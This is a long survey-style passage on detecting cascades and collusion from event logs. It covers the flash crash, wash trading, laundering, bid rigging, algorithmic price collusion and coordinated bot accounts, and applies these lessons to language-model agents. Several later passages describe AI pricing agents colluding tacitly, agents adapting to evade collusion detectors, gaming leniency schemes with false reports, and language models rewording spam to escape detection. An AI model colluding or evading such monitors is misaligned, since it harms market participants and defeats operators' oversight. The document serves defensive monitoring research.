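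If n is below 1, each chain eventually dies out, the average rate is μ / (1 − n), and n is also the share of events that other events triggered. One outside event a minute leads to two events a minute in total when n = 0.5, 10 when n = 0.9 and 100 when n = 0.99. At n = 1 the system is critical, like a temporal network at the threshold where influence can keep spreading.

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying Reflexivity in Financial Markets*, fitted this model to price changes in the E-mini. They estimated that the triggered share, n, rose from about 30% in 1998 to more than 70% from 2007 onward. During the flash crash, n rose close to 1. It did not rise this way on 27 April 2010, when a downgrade of Greek debt moved prices sharply. This suggested that n could distinguish cascades from reactions to news, and perhaps warn of a crash.

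Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical Reflexivity in Financial Markets*, used the same kind of model and found that n was close to 1 throughout 1998–2011, which would rule it out as an alarm. The two studies differed mainly in φ. Filimonov and Sornette assumed that the effect of an event fades exponentially and estimated n over short periods, while Hardiman and colleagues found effects that fade slowly and last for days. On their account, markets had not become more self-driven, but reactions had sped up, so more of them fell within the short periods that Filimonov and Sornette examined.

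Filimonov and Sornette replied in 2015 that slow-fading models can wrongly give values of n near 1, for example when the data contain outliers or mix calm and busy periods. Estimates of n therefore depend heavily on assumptions that the data alone may not settle.

There is a further problem for anyone who hopes that n adds something to activity counts. Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014) showed that if the model holds, an analyst can estimate n from the number of events in each of many long windows:

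n ≈ 1 − √(mean / variance)

Suppose a company's agents send about 200 messages an hour by day and none at night, and no message triggers another. With one-hour windows, the mean is 100 and the variance is about 10,000, so the estimate is 0.9. An operator would wrongly conclude that 90% of the messages were reactions to other messages.

Operators could avoid much of this trouble by using agent logs. Many systems record which message an agent was answering, so an operator can calculate the average number of responses per message. This gives a branching ratio without fitting φ, but it misses influence through shared files or memory. An analyst can also estimate which agents trigger which others by fitting a version of the model with a separate φ for each pair. Only this version uses the wiring between agents, and it needs far more data.

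### Price breaks within a second

Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology Beyond Human Response Time*, looked for much smaller crashes and spikes. They found 18,520 cases in US markets between 2006 and 2011 in which a share price moved in one direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds. The statistical pattern of these events changed at durations of around a second or less, too fast for people to react. Johnson and colleagues attributed this change to crowds of algorithms competing with similar strategies.

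Other researchers found simpler causes. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) blamed market rules, especially a type of order that lets a trader take a series of worsening prices on one exchange without checking the others. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) found that a single order caused the largest part of the price change in at least 60% of the breaks they studied. Most of these breaks were therefore probably not cascades, even though their speed and shape made them look like interactions between machines.

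Public price data don't identify traders, so they can't fully settle whether the selling came from one large order or from a crowd of sellers. An account-level log would show one large order as a star, with one seller linked to many buyers, and a crowd as many sellers acting within milliseconds of each other. Counting the sellers would be enough to tell the two apart.

### Later breaks and circuit breakers

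Other sudden price moves followed. US Treasury bond prices jumped and fell back within minutes on 15 October 2014, and official investigators found no single cause. The pound fell by about 9% against the dollar early on 7 October 2016. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly entered an order for $444 billion. According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the bank's controls blocked part of the order, but Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares, and European prices briefly dropped. A strict limit on order size would have prevented this.

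Few researchers have mapped who traded with whom in these later events, and none seems to have counted temporal motifs. The main account-level study of a crash is therefore still the one by Kirilenko and colleagues, which covers one contract on one exchange.

Regulators and exchanges have relied mostly on circuit breakers, which pause trading when a price moves too far. A circuit breaker stopped the fall on 6 May. Duffy (2010), testifying for CME, the company that runs the exchange, said that the E-mini fell 12.75 points in about half a second on sales of 1,100 contracts. The exchange's rule let a chain of automatic sell orders move the price by at most six points. During the pause, traders could add, change or cancel orders but not trade, and an auction then set a new starting price.

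CME Group (2010) credits this pause with bringing buyers back and leading to the recovery. The claim is plausible because prices stabilised as soon as trading resumed, even though the sell program was still running. However, CME has an interest in praising its own safeguard, and nobody can know what would have happened without the pause. Kirilenko and colleagues also recommend short pauses followed by a coordinated restart.

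Pauses can do harm when they are not coordinated. The second crisis on 6 May grew partly out of firms' own automatic pauses, because many potential buyers stopped trading at once. After the crash, US regulators introduced a five-minute pause for any share that moved 10% within five minutes, at first only for large companies. On 24 August 2015, a later version of this rule caused nearly 1,300 pauses, which made it hard to value funds that held the paused shares. When the pound fell in 2016, a pause in currency futures appears to have led some dealers to withdraw from the rest of the market, because they used futures prices to set their own.

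### Lessons for language-model agents

The feedback loop behind the flash crash could easily occur among language-model agents. The sell program's designers treated volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. A purchasing agent that orders more inventory whenever sales rise would make the same mistake if other agents were just reselling the goods to one another. An operator could look for this by comparing the number of sales with the number of goods that reach a final customer.

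Other features of the E-mini market are harder to reproduce. Every E-mini trader responded to one price, and the exchange could set a limit on it. A team of coding agents has no equivalent number, although an operator can limit spending, refunds or the length of a backlog. The exchange also had a complete record of trades in their exact order. When agents belong to different companies, their records are spread across many places, as records of share trades were across US exchanges in 2010, before regulators built a combined audit trail.

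Network analysis may suit agents better than exchange traders in one respect. The exchange matched traders by price and time, so a link between two accounts revealed little about their relationship. Agents usually choose whom to contact or follow an assigned structure, so an unexpected link between two of them may mean more. The weak case for motifs in the flash crash therefore doesn't show that they would fail among agents. Markets where traders choose their partners, or trade with themselves to create false activity (wash trading), are a closer comparison.

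Language models also respond more slowly than the fastest traders, often taking several seconds rather than milliseconds. An operator would usually have more time to notice a cascade among agents than among traders, but a five-second pause might end before some agents had finished a single reply. To be useful, a pause would have to last longer than the slowest task the agents commonly perform.

Restarting would need as much planning as stopping. The exchange used an auction to bring all the waiting orders together before trading resumed. If an operator unpauses a thousand agents at once, they may all act at the same time, as after an outage, and some may buy at outdated prices. The exchanges were also able to cancel the worst trades of 6 May that evening, but an operator can't recall an email that an agent has sent to a customer.

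## Finding collusion in trades, tenders and prices

Some kinds of collusion leave a much clearer record than others. Wash traders trade with one another, so the exchange records their dealings. Members of a bidding cartel have no recorded dealings with each other, but they keep appearing at the same auctions. Sellers that use pricing programs may leave only prices that move together.

### Wash trading

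Wash traders buy and sell an asset with no net change in what anyone holds, usually to make the asset look popular. Suppose A sells 100 tokens to B at 9:00, B sells them to C at 9:10, and C sells them back to A at 9:20. The exchange records 300 tokens of trading, but everyone ends up with what they had at the start. These trades form a cyclic triangle, one of the 36 three-event motifs.

A search for exact cycles would fail if C split the last sale in two or added another account. Victor and Weintraud (2021), in *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges*, instead searched for groups whose holdings return to where they began. They studied 8.9 million trades on IDEX and EtherDelta, two exchanges that record every trade and the accounts involved on a public ledger. Their method has four steps:

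1. For each token, draw a link from every seller to every buyer, labelled with the number of trades.
2. Find groups in which links lead from every account to every other. Subtract one trade from each link and search again, until no links remain. Keep the groups that turn up at least 100 times.
3. Add up each account's purchases and sales within one hour. If every account's net change is at most 1% of the average trade size, label the trades as wash trades. Otherwise, remove the last trade and try again.
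4. Repeat step 3 on the remaining trades with windows of a day and a week.

The exact order of trades matters little, except that the method only removes the last trade. An unrelated trade at the start of the window therefore stays in the sum and can hide a cycle that follows.

Victor and Weintraud found $159 million of wash trading, which affected more than 30% of the tokens on each exchange. They had no independent list of wash trades to check against, so they relied on the legal definition and strict settings, and they describe the result as a lower bound. Honest speculators could trade back and forth by chance, but the typical account traded only once with each partner, so 100 loops within one group would be very unlikely to happen by chance. Almost half of the $159 million came from accounts trading with themselves, which an exchange could block without network analysis.

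Many wash traders avoid cycles. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) analysed 67.7 million trades on Polymarket, a prediction market where people buy shares that pay out if an event happens. In one market, 95 shares passed through a chain of 985 trades among 16 wallets (accounts). The first wallet had bought them from outsiders and the last sold them to outsiders, so the chain never closed. In another market, two wallets traded the same 7,291 shares back and forth about 90 times in half an hour, until an outsider's order happened to match one of theirs and broke the loop.

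Sirolly and colleagues therefore look for groups that trade almost entirely among themselves. Each wallet starts with a score between 0 and 1, which is the share of its trading in markets where it closed a position, meaning that it got rid of nearly everything it had built up. The program then recalculates every score until the scores settle:

new score = ½ × starting score + ½ × average score of trading partners

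The average gives more weight to partners the wallet trades with more. An honest market maker that always closes its positions starts with a score of 1, but drops to 0.7 if its partners average 0.4. Wallets that always close their positions and trade only with one another stay at 1. The program flags a trade if both wallets score above a threshold. It sets the threshold for each market so that wallets above it trade little with the rest.

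Positions that traders opened and later closed made up about 67% of all trading, so closing a position is much too common to be suspicious by itself. Taking into account who traded with whom narrowed the suspicious share to 24%. If most of that 24% is wash trading, the network of trading partners is much more informative than just checking whether traders closed their positions.

Sirolly and colleagues had no confirmed cases either, so they looked for wallets that sent money directly to one another and therefore probably had the same owner. They found 1,028 such wallets that had traded 792 million shares and lost only $511 between them. The program flagged 99.9% of the trading within this group, but only 56% in another group with linked funding. The program does not use timing, so timing provided a further check. Among wallets that had closed a position, 44% of those with high scores typically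 did so within a minute, compared with 6% of those with low scores.

There is less evidence about false alarms. At fixed thresholds of 0.8 or more, the program flagged almost nothing before June 2024. If it often misclassified honest trading as wash trading, it would probably have flagged some in every period.

Searching for cycles can still reveal trades that this method misses. Sirolly and colleagues ran an adapted version of Victor and Weintraud's method on Polymarket, and it found only 26.5% of the trading that their own method had flagged. But in a ring of 890 wallets that traded in triangles, the adapted method caught 72% of the trading and their own caught 9%. Some of the triangles did not close, which lowered the wallets' starting scores.

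Estimates of wash trading depend on the pattern an analyst looks for. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) counts only self-trades and immediate round trips, and puts the median share at 0.97% across 600 Polymarket markets. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) applies Sirolly and colleagues' method to a different set of Polymarket markets and flags 13.8% of traded shares. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025) uses several tests to study joke cryptocurrencies. It finds 75% of its wash-trading events only by testing for traders who bought and sold without taking any market risk, and another 4% only by searching for circular trading.

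All of these methods require data on which accounts traded. Centralised exchanges usually leave this out of their public data, so analysts can look only for indirect signs such as unnatural trade sizes, according to *Detecting unusual trading patterns on cryptocurrency exchanges by means of complexity measures* (2026).

Shopping agents could do something similar by placing fake orders to improve a seller's ranking, then returning the goods. But a closed group would be weaker evidence of collusion among agents than on Polymarket, because a company's coding agents have good reasons to work almost entirely with one another. An operator would need to look for closed groups among agents that are supposed to serve different owners.

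### Money laundering

Launderers also move money through chains of accounts, but they want to hide its origin and often send it somewhere new, so a search for cycles would miss much laundering. In a pattern called scatter-gather, one account sends money to many others, which forward it to a single destination. Timing defines some other patterns. *Tide* (2026) gives the example of apparently unrelated people who deposit cash at nearly the same time to prepare a larger transfer.

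A strict motif can miss scatter-gather because the transfers can happen in different orders. One intermediary may forward its share before another has received anything. *BlazingAML* (Ye, Laxman and colleagues, 2026) lets analysts describe patterns with any number of intermediaries and only a partial order on the transfers. For instance, an analyst could require each intermediary to receive money before sending it on, which makes every route a time-respecting path.

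Many innocent accounts show the same patterns. An employer paying wages sends money to many accounts, and a shop receives money from many. Ye and colleagues therefore treat patterns as input to a classifier, not as proof. They count how many patterns each transfer belongs to and give the classifier those counts, along with details such as the amount. On test data released by IBM, the classifier did much better with the counts than without them.

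Those data are simulated, so the labels are certain. But the simulator is designed to generate laundering patterns with these shapes, so counting the shapes may help less with real bank records.

### Bidding cartels

When a public body buys something by auction, firms can agree in advance who will win. The others submit high bids to make the auction look competitive. *A network approach to cartel detection in public auction markets* (Wachs and Kertész, 2019) argues that such an agreement is easier to maintain among firms that often bid in the same auctions and rarely face outsiders.

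They link two firms if both bid on the same contract. The weight of the link is the number of contracts both firms bid on, divided by the number that at least one of them bid on. A program then finds small groups with strong internal links, and two measures describe each group:

- **Coherence** is the geometric mean of the weights inside the group divided by their ordinary mean. Three firms with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 score 1, while weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 give about 0.71.
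- **Exclusivity** is the group's internal weight divided by its total weight, including links to outsiders. If the internal links add up to 1.5 and the outside links to 0.5, exclusivity is 0.75.

Wachs and Kertész tested this on auctions to supply Ohio schools with milk in the 1980s. Representatives of two dairies had confessed to rigging bids around Cincinnati with a third, so the researchers had a known cartel to look for. They called a group suspicious if both measures were high compared with their values in networks made by shuffling the bidders among contracts.

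| Ohio groups, over ten years | Total | Flagged as suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Cartel (one group each year) | 10 | 9 |
| Other groups | 176 | 22 (12.5%) |

Only nine of the 31 flagged groups were the cartel, even though the market was known to contain one. Wachs and Kertész point out that some of the other 22 may also have been colluding. However, the ten cartel groups are the same three dairies in ten different years, so flagging nine of them is much weaker evidence than flagging nine separate cartels.

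Geography may explain some of the false alarms. Milk is expensive to transport, so neighbouring dairies will keep bidding for the same nearby schools even without colluding. The shuffled networks ignored distance, which makes these dairies look unusually closely linked. Bid amounts can help distinguish collusion from proximity. In earlier work on the same market, Porter and Zona found that cartel members often bid less for schools farther away, which is hard to explain by costs.

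The researchers also examined nearly 150,000 public contracts in the Republic of Georgia, where the competition authority had not confirmed any cartels in public procurement. With no known cases to check against, they compared the suspicious groups with other groups on four common signs of collusion.

| | Suspicious groups | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Average price, as a share of the most the buyer would pay | 93.8% | 91.4% |
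| Coefficient of variation of prices | 0.098 | 0.117 |
| Coefficient of variation of bids for the same contract | 0.047 | 0.055 |
| Groups in which one member formally protested another's win | 13.4% | 23.7% |

All four differences point towards collusion, but they are small compared with the spread within each set of groups, and the fourth disappeared when the researchers included groups with fewer contracts. Firms in a small, specialised market might also charge more without colluding. A simulation gave similar results, but its firms were programmed to cooperate with firms they met often, which made those results almost inevitable.

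Wachs and Kertész describe their features as "more necessary than sufficient" for a cartel and suggest using them to choose which groups to investigate. Even "necessary" may be too strong, because firms can also collude by staying out of each other's markets. These firms would never bid on the same contract, so the network would not link them.

### Prices that move together

Sellers can also collude without exchanging messages, if each learns that undercutting the others is unprofitable. Economists call this tacit collusion. The best evidence that pricing programs collude this way outside the laboratory comes from German petrol stations, which must report every price change to the government in real time. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used these records for 2016 to 2018 in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*.

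The records don't show which stations used pricing software, so the researchers inferred it from changes in behaviour. They looked for sudden shifts in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures had their sharpest shifts within the same four weeks. About 30% of stations qualified, and most of the shifts came in mid-2017, when the software became widely available.

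Adopters might have earned more anyway, perhaps because they had better managers. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of stations in its brand that had adopted. They then compared margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices:

| Market | Change in average margin |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No significant change |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
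| Two stations, both adopt | Up 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38% |

Hammond and colleagues quote 28% for markets with two competitors, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In the published version, Assad and colleagues (2024) report the same pattern for markets with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted.

If the software only predicted demand better, a station with no local rivals should have gained too. The increase also began only about a year after both stations adopted the software, as it might if the programs needed time to learn. By then, each station was no more likely to match a rival's price increase, but it was more likely to match a cut immediately, which gives a rival that expects this less reason to cut.

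The study's definition of an adopter partly accounts for the faster reactions, but not for the difference between cuts and increases. The researchers conclude that the programs probably learned to collude tacitly, though they say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any company they mention.

### Inferring links from who follows whom

An analyst could turn price records into a network by drawing a link from station A to station B whenever B changes its price soon after A. Suppose A cuts its price 50 times in a month, and B follows with its own cut within five minutes on 30 of those occasions. If B made ten cuts a day at random moments, chance would produce only about two matches. B's timing is clearly related to A's, but both stations may be reacting to something else.

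Shared costs are the most obvious alternative explanation. If wholesale petrol becomes cheaper and A's program reacts in one minute and B's in four, B will seem to follow A even if neither monitors the other. An analyst can reduce this problem by using only price cuts that A made while wholesale prices were steady, or by checking whether B also seems to follow stations hundreds of kilometres away. Checking margins also helps, because sellers that merely pass on shared costs keep roughly the same margins.

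Shared software is harder to rule out. Two stations that buy the same program may raise prices together, and increase their margins, because it makes the same forecast for both. Assad and colleagues cite theoretical work by Hansen, Misra and Pai in which programs arrive at high prices through correlated mistakes. The software company might also coordinate its customers deliberately. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, describe the company in this case as a hub and the adopters as its spokes. The company does not appear in the price log, so a list of who uses which software may be more useful than a network inferred from timing. The same applies to agents that run on the same language model.

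*Needles in a haystack* (2025) uses a more careful version of this approach on 2.9 million trades reported by US company insiders. It links insiders at the same company if they trade at similar times, then compares the network with two null models. One accounts for rules about when insiders may trade, and the other for news that everyone sees. The remaining links included two clusters of family members who consistently traded together. This is good evidence that the method finds real relationships, but it doesn't show that anyone broke the law.

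Even a real link from A to B would not show that the two stations collude. A competitive station also matches its rival's cuts to avoid losing customers, and Shell had offered price matching in Germany since 2015. Collusion and competition differ in how prices move over time. An operator of an agent marketplace could test for this by making one seller's agent cut its price at random times and observing how the others respond. Random timing rules out shared costs as the explanation, and the length and severity of the response would show whether undercutting is still profitable.

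### Antitrust methods for AI agents

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) argues that five kinds of antitrust method could work for AI agents with some adaptation. The paper is mostly conceptual and doesn't test all five.

| Method | Human example | Version for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Fines, bans from bidding | Penalties during training, loss of tools, exclusion from a market |
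| Leniency | Immunity for the first firm to confess | Immunity for the first agent to report the others |
| Monitoring | Checks for suspicious bids, audits | Logs of messages, actions and memory; random audits |
| Market design | Sealed bids | Delayed information about rivals, changing partners, a mix of models |
| Governance | Independent oversight | Separate teams for running agents and detecting collusion |

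Monitoring seems the easiest to transfer, because agents can record far more than firms do. Idowu and colleagues report a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which pricing programs almost entirely stopped colluding once there was a large enough penalty for pricing above the market average. That penalty needs no network, but it would also punish sellers that charge more for a better product.

Leniency looks less promising because a program that has learned to keep prices high, unlike a cartel member who knows what it agreed to, may have no internal record of an agreement to report. Agents might also file false reports against competitors, or take turns colluding and reporting to collect the reward.

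Other obstacles affect several methods. Developers can copy or slightly modify a punished agent and release it under a new name. It can be hard to tell which agent, or which part of its training, caused the collusion. Agents that learn what the detector looks for may add noise or rotate their behaviour. Similar training data can make agents act alike without coordinating. In a new kind of market, nobody knows what honest competition would look like.

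The last two problems are especially serious for network analysis, which needs a null model. Petrol researchers could compare adopters with stations that still set prices by hand. In a market where every seller uses an agent, no such comparison group exists, so the operator may have to create one by running the same agents in isolation or mixing in different models.

One proposed market design gives agents a new pseudonym for each deal. This makes it harder for them to form partnerships, but it would also prevent outside researchers from seeing which agents repeatedly deal with each other. To track this, the operator would have to keep a private record of which pseudonyms belong to which agent.

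### Where event data are enough

How much the event network reveals depends on whether the colluders have to interact in order to collude.

| Form of collusion | Pattern in the event log | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wash trading | Trades within a closed group that leave holdings almost unchanged | Common ownership or an agreement |
| Laundering | Cycles, scatter-gather, synchronised deposits | The source of the money |
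| Rigged bidding | The same firms meet repeatedly and rarely face outsiders | Bids, costs and locations |
| Dividing up a market | Firms that could compete never meet | Which customers each could have served |
| Tacit price collusion | Usually none between sellers; price changes that follow one another | Costs, margins and responses to price cuts |

Only wash trading can almost be detected from events alone, and even there the amounts traded matter as much as the links. For rigged bidding, the network can shorten the list of groups to investigate. For tacit collusion, an analyst should start with margins, then use the timing of price changes to work out how the sellers keep those margins high.

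In most of this work, who deals with whom has proved more useful than exact timing. The milk study combined each year's auctions and ignored their order, and the Polymarket method uses the order of trades only to see when a wallet has closed a position. Both need a long record of behaviour, so neither gives an early warning. This matters less for a long-lived cartel than for a crash.

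## Bot accounts on social platforms and Wikipedia

Accounts controlled by the same spammer often take the same action, such as liking a particular page, at about the same time, but they have no reason to write to one another. An analyst can therefore build a co-action network, which links two accounts whenever they act alike, even if the log contains no event between them.

### Linking accounts that act alike

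Most methods follow roughly the same steps:

1. Choose an action, such as sharing a web address or following an account.
2. Link two accounts if both take this action on the same target within a short window.
3. Give each link a weight that grows with the number of matches, usually relative to how active the two accounts are.
4. Remove the links that chance could easily explain.
5. Group the accounts that are still connected.

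*A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) compares several versions of this approach. One toolkit it covers can link accounts that retweet or reply to the same post, share the same web address, or post identical or similar text. Many people share a popular news story, but two strangers rarely share the same stories within seconds of each other repeatedly.

A short time window misses slow campaigns, while a long one links people who came across the same popular story independently.

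### SynchroTrap at Facebook

*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes the largest published test of this idea, in which a program called SynchroTrap ran at Facebook and Instagram for over ten months. The researchers expected malicious accounts to act together because attackers have a limited number of machines and their customers often want a certain number of likes by a certain date.

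SynchroTrap records each action as an account, a time and a "constraint object". For logins and photo uploads, this object is the internet address the action came from. For likes, follows and app installations, it is the target. Two actions match if they have the same object and happen within, for example, an hour of each other. The similarity of two accounts is

matches / (actions by A + actions by B − matches)

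Suppose A uploads photos at 9:00, 13:00 and 18:00, and B uploads photos from the same address at 9:40, 13:20 and 22:00. Two pairs of uploads match, so the similarity is 2 / (3 + 3 − 2) = 0.5.

The program keeps pairs of accounts above a threshold and groups connected accounts into clusters. It then discards clusters of 200 accounts or fewer, because Facebook's security team had found that almost all accounts in larger clusters were malicious. It would therefore miss a ring of ten colluding agents.

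In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns with more than two million accounts. Facebook's security team checked random samples by hand.

| Action | Campaigns | Accounts | Confirmed malicious in samples | Accounts Facebook's other methods had missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page likes | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% | 555,000 |
| Instagram follows | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% | 523,000 |
| App installations | 74 | 164,000 | 100% | No comparison |
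| Photo uploads | 29 | 120,000 | 100% | No comparison |
| Logins | 321 | 564,000 | 100% | 552,000 |

The last column is good evidence that co-action networks add something to activity counts. Facebook's many existing methods for detecting abrupt changes in activity had missed at least three-quarters of the accounts in each of the three comparisons. However, the results don't show how much of the gain came from timing. A thousand accounts that share one internet address might look suspicious even without timestamps, although some addresses had more than 100,000 legitimate-looking users a day.

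Even at 99% precision, SynchroTrap flagged about 7,300 real users if the sample for page likes was representative. Nobody knows how many malicious accounts it missed.

SynchroTrap was also too slow to stop a campaign as it started. It compared accounts daily and combined the results weekly, and the weekly job alone took up to 15 hours on 200 machines. Facebook could still cancel the fake likes afterwards and use the addresses and pages involved to build faster filters.

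Operators of malicious accounts adapt to whatever a detector measures. Over SynchroTrap's first 11 weeks, the number of accounts it caught stayed fairly steady for logins, installations and uploads, but fell after the first month for page likes and Instagram follows. Cao and colleagues suspect that attackers had run out of accounts or paused their campaigns. The attackers might also have learned to avoid detection, and the number of accounts caught is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

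Cao and colleagues also tried to prove a limit on how many accounts evasive attackers could have act on one target without detection. If a week contains w matching windows, the number of accounts is less than the number of ways to choose half of those windows. For one-hour windows, that limit is about 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts. The true limit may be far lower, but this one is too high to restrict attackers in practice.

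### Comparing times alone

DeBot, which Chavoshi, Hamooni and Mueen introduced in 2016, looks for Twitter accounts that post in synchrony, whatever they post about. It uses dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses one timeline to fit another as closely as possible. For example, warping matches an account that posts at 9:00, 9:10 and 9:30 with one that posts at 9:01, 9:12 and 9:33. To avoid comparing every pair of accounts, DeBot hashes the timelines so that similar ones get similar short codes.

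Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, treat DeBot and SynchroTrap as special cases of a general framework. The analyst first chooses a behaviour that independent users would be unlikely to share, and links each account to the things it used or did. The analyst then links accounts that have enough of these in common, and looks for clusters. Pacheco and colleagues tried this on Twitter with five kinds of behaviour:

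| Shared behaviour | Accounts linked | Examples of what turned up |
|---|---|---|
| Account names | Those that used the same name at different times | Accounts that took over other users' names |
| Images | The 1% of links with the most similar images | Groups for and against the Hong Kong protests |
| Hashtags | Those with identical sequences of at least five in a day | Users of a gun-control app; casino promoters |
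| Retweets | The 0.5% of links with the most similar retweets | Groups for and against Syria's White Helmets, a volunteer rescue organisation |
| Posting times | The 0.5% of links with the most similar times | Cryptocurrency promoters, spammers, advertisers |

The last test built its network from timestamps alone. It divided time into 30-minute intervals and compared the intervals in which accounts posted, giving less weight to intervals when many accounts were active. It excluded accounts with fewer than eight messages, because two people can easily post once or twice in the same half-hour by chance.

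Pacheco and colleagues looked for "pump and dump" schemes, in which fraudsters promote a cryptocurrency they own and then sell it. They found some, but precision was low because many of the synchronised accounts were posting about something else. They could detect coordination well enough from timing, but had to read the tweets to learn its purpose.

In one week of December 2017, the prices of three cryptocurrencies spiked after large volumes of synchronised tweets about them, which hints that such tweets could give early warning. But the researchers picked out this week afterwards, and they say it is hard to attribute such price changes to a single cause.

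Another weakness of keeping the top 0.5% of links is that some links will always qualify, even if no accounts are coordinated. Pacheco and colleagues left a comparison with shuffled data for future work.

### Groups that change over time

Many studies combine weeks of activity into one network, which can show groups that never existed. *Temporal Nuances of Coordination Network Semantics* (2021) gives a simple example in which accounts A and B act together early on for one reason, and B and C act together much later for another. The combined network puts all three in one group, although A and C may have nothing to do with each other.

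In *Temporal Dynamics of Coordinated Online Behavior*, Tardelli, Nizzoli and colleagues (2023) studied Twitter before the 2019 UK election and the 2020 US election. They used week-long windows, each starting a day after the previous one. In each window, they linked accounts with similar activity, and they followed the resulting groups from window to window.

The old and new methods often gave groups different members at any given time, although 14 of the 17 groups in the whole-period networks shared more than 60% of their members with one of the changing groups. Only three whole-period groups closely matched their changing counterparts throughout, and three others matched them to a lesser extent. For the rest, fewer than 40% of the two versions' combined accounts appeared in both.

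The combined network also hid differences in timing. It contained one large group of Labour supporters, while the weekly networks split them into three groups with similar views but different patterns of activity. One of the three almost doubled in size in late November 2019.

One group that promoted tactical voting stayed about the same size while many accounts left and later returned, so a simple count of members would miss this turnover. Some of the turnover may come from the method, since accounts on the border between two similar groups could switch back and forth without changing their behaviour much. Most moves were between groups with similar politics.

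The researchers also tested the methods on labeled accounts, some from an information operation in Honduras and the rest from a comparable set of genuine accounts. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of flagged accounts that are inauthentic with the share of inauthentic accounts found. A perfect score is 1.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| One network for the whole period | 0.82 |
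| Changing network, best window settings | 0.91 |
| Changing network, worst window settings | 0.75 |

Taking time into account improved detection only with suitable settings. Three-day windows starting two days apart worked best, but the researchers found these settings by trying many combinations on the labelled accounts themselves. An operator without labels could easily choose settings that perform worse than a method that ignores time. The test was also easier than real monitoring, where genuine accounts vastly outnumber inauthentic ones.

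### Fans, activists and other false alarms

Genuine users also act together. The members of one group in the UK election study were activists protesting a change in the pension age for women born in the 1950s. The largest hashtag group that Pacheco and colleagues found on one day had 404 accounts, all tweeting through an app that called for stricter gun control whenever someone died from gun violence. Thousands of independent readers can also post identical messages by using the share buttons on news websites.

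Checking whether the accounts are automated doesn't solve this problem. Pacheco and colleagues checked bot-detector scores for three of their sets of coordinated accounts. In two of the three, most of the accounts looked human, so a filter that kept only likely bots would have discarded them, including any run by people working together on a malicious campaign.

One way researchers have tried to reduce false alarms is to require more evidence from each account. For shared images, Pacheco and colleagues could raise precision by requiring more images per account. This was unnecessary for the White Helmets retweets, where precision was high at every level of evidence.

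Another response is to choose behaviour that is suspicious in itself. In March 2017, for example, 23 accounts took the same name, known for an offensive tweet about President Obama, within five days, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for this. Choosing such behaviour probably also helps explain SynchroTrap's low error rates. For page likes, it compared accounts across all the pages they had liked over a period such as a week. Many fans may like one page within the same hour, but they will usually like different pages otherwise, which lowers their similarity.

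Tardelli and colleagues define coordination more broadly, as any unexpected similarity, harmful or not. After finding a group, the analyst has to judge separately whether it is harmful, for example by how much propaganda it shares. This avoids accusing activists of fraud, but the network alone is then not enough to decide whether to suspend anyone.

### Detection in 2025 and 2026

The basic approach to detecting bot accounts has changed less than the accounts themselves. *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media* (2025) lists similar behaviour, correlated timing, repeated content and network structure as recently used signals. It also distinguishes deliberate manipulation from unplanned synchronisation. *Insights into using temporal coordinated behaviour to explore connections between social media*, by Sartori, Tardelli and colleagues, still describes static networks as typical.

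Newer work combines more kinds of evidence. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues stress in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* that accounts in an influence campaign may not look unusual individually. Researchers are also still studying how to choose the time window, and *Setting the clock* (2026) is devoted to evaluating that choice.

Language models make it harder to find bot accounts by comparing their text. Pacheco and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that an operator could use a model such as GPT-2 to reword every message. They compared hashtags partly because reworded messages would probably keep them. An account run by a current model could also vary its hashtags and posting times. But if a customer pays for likes on a page, the accounts still have to like that page, so shared targets should be harder to disguise than shared wording.

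The error rates above don't show whether this holds in practice, because SynchroTrap's figures are from 2013 and the Honduras accounts from 2019, before language models could convincingly run an account on their own. False alarms could become more common if many unrelated accounts run on the same model. Researchers have begun to apply co-action networks to agents run by language models, on Moltbook and in simulated influence campaigns.

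### The Wikipedia bot fights

Wikipedia's bots work openly under accounts that its editors have approved for specific tasks, and the site keeps a public history of every edit. This let a second team of researchers check what a striking pattern in that history meant.

Bots on Wikipedia often revert one another, restoring a page to its state before another bot's edit. Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017), in *Even good bots fight*, studied reverts in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. Bots on the English edition reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, while human editors averaged three reverts.

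Tsvetkova and colleagues gave each pair of editors a running score, which rose by one when the first reverted the second and fell by one when the second reverted the first. Plotted over time, a one-sided relationship produces a steadily rising line, while a back-and-forth exchange produces a jagged line near zero. The lines for bots were more jagged than those for humans. Bots also reverted each other slowly, with a typical gap of about a month between reverts. The researchers concluded that bots designed to be helpful got into "fights" that sometimes lasted for years.

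The paper gave some reasons for caution: bots edit far more than people do, reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of humans', and most of the disagreement was between bots that maintained links between language editions.

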